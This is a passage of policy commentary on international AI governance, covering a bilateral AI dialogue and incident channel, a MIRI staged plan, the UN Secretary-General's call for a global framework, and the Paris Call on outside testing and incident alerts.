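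Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed in September to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These resemble the early steps in MIRI's plan, which begins with joint declarations and secure communications and limits training only later. Even the yearly disclosures that MIRI proposes for the second stage would leave out the weights. If both sides agreed, they could use the incident channel to give advance notice of the release of a strong model, without a new treaty.

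On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His call is not binding and leaves the framework's content to governments. Even if governments meet his deadline, open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models at hacking before the framework exists, provided they keep trailing closed models by as little as they do now.

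The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to a review treaty. Six countries and ten companies signed it, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed.
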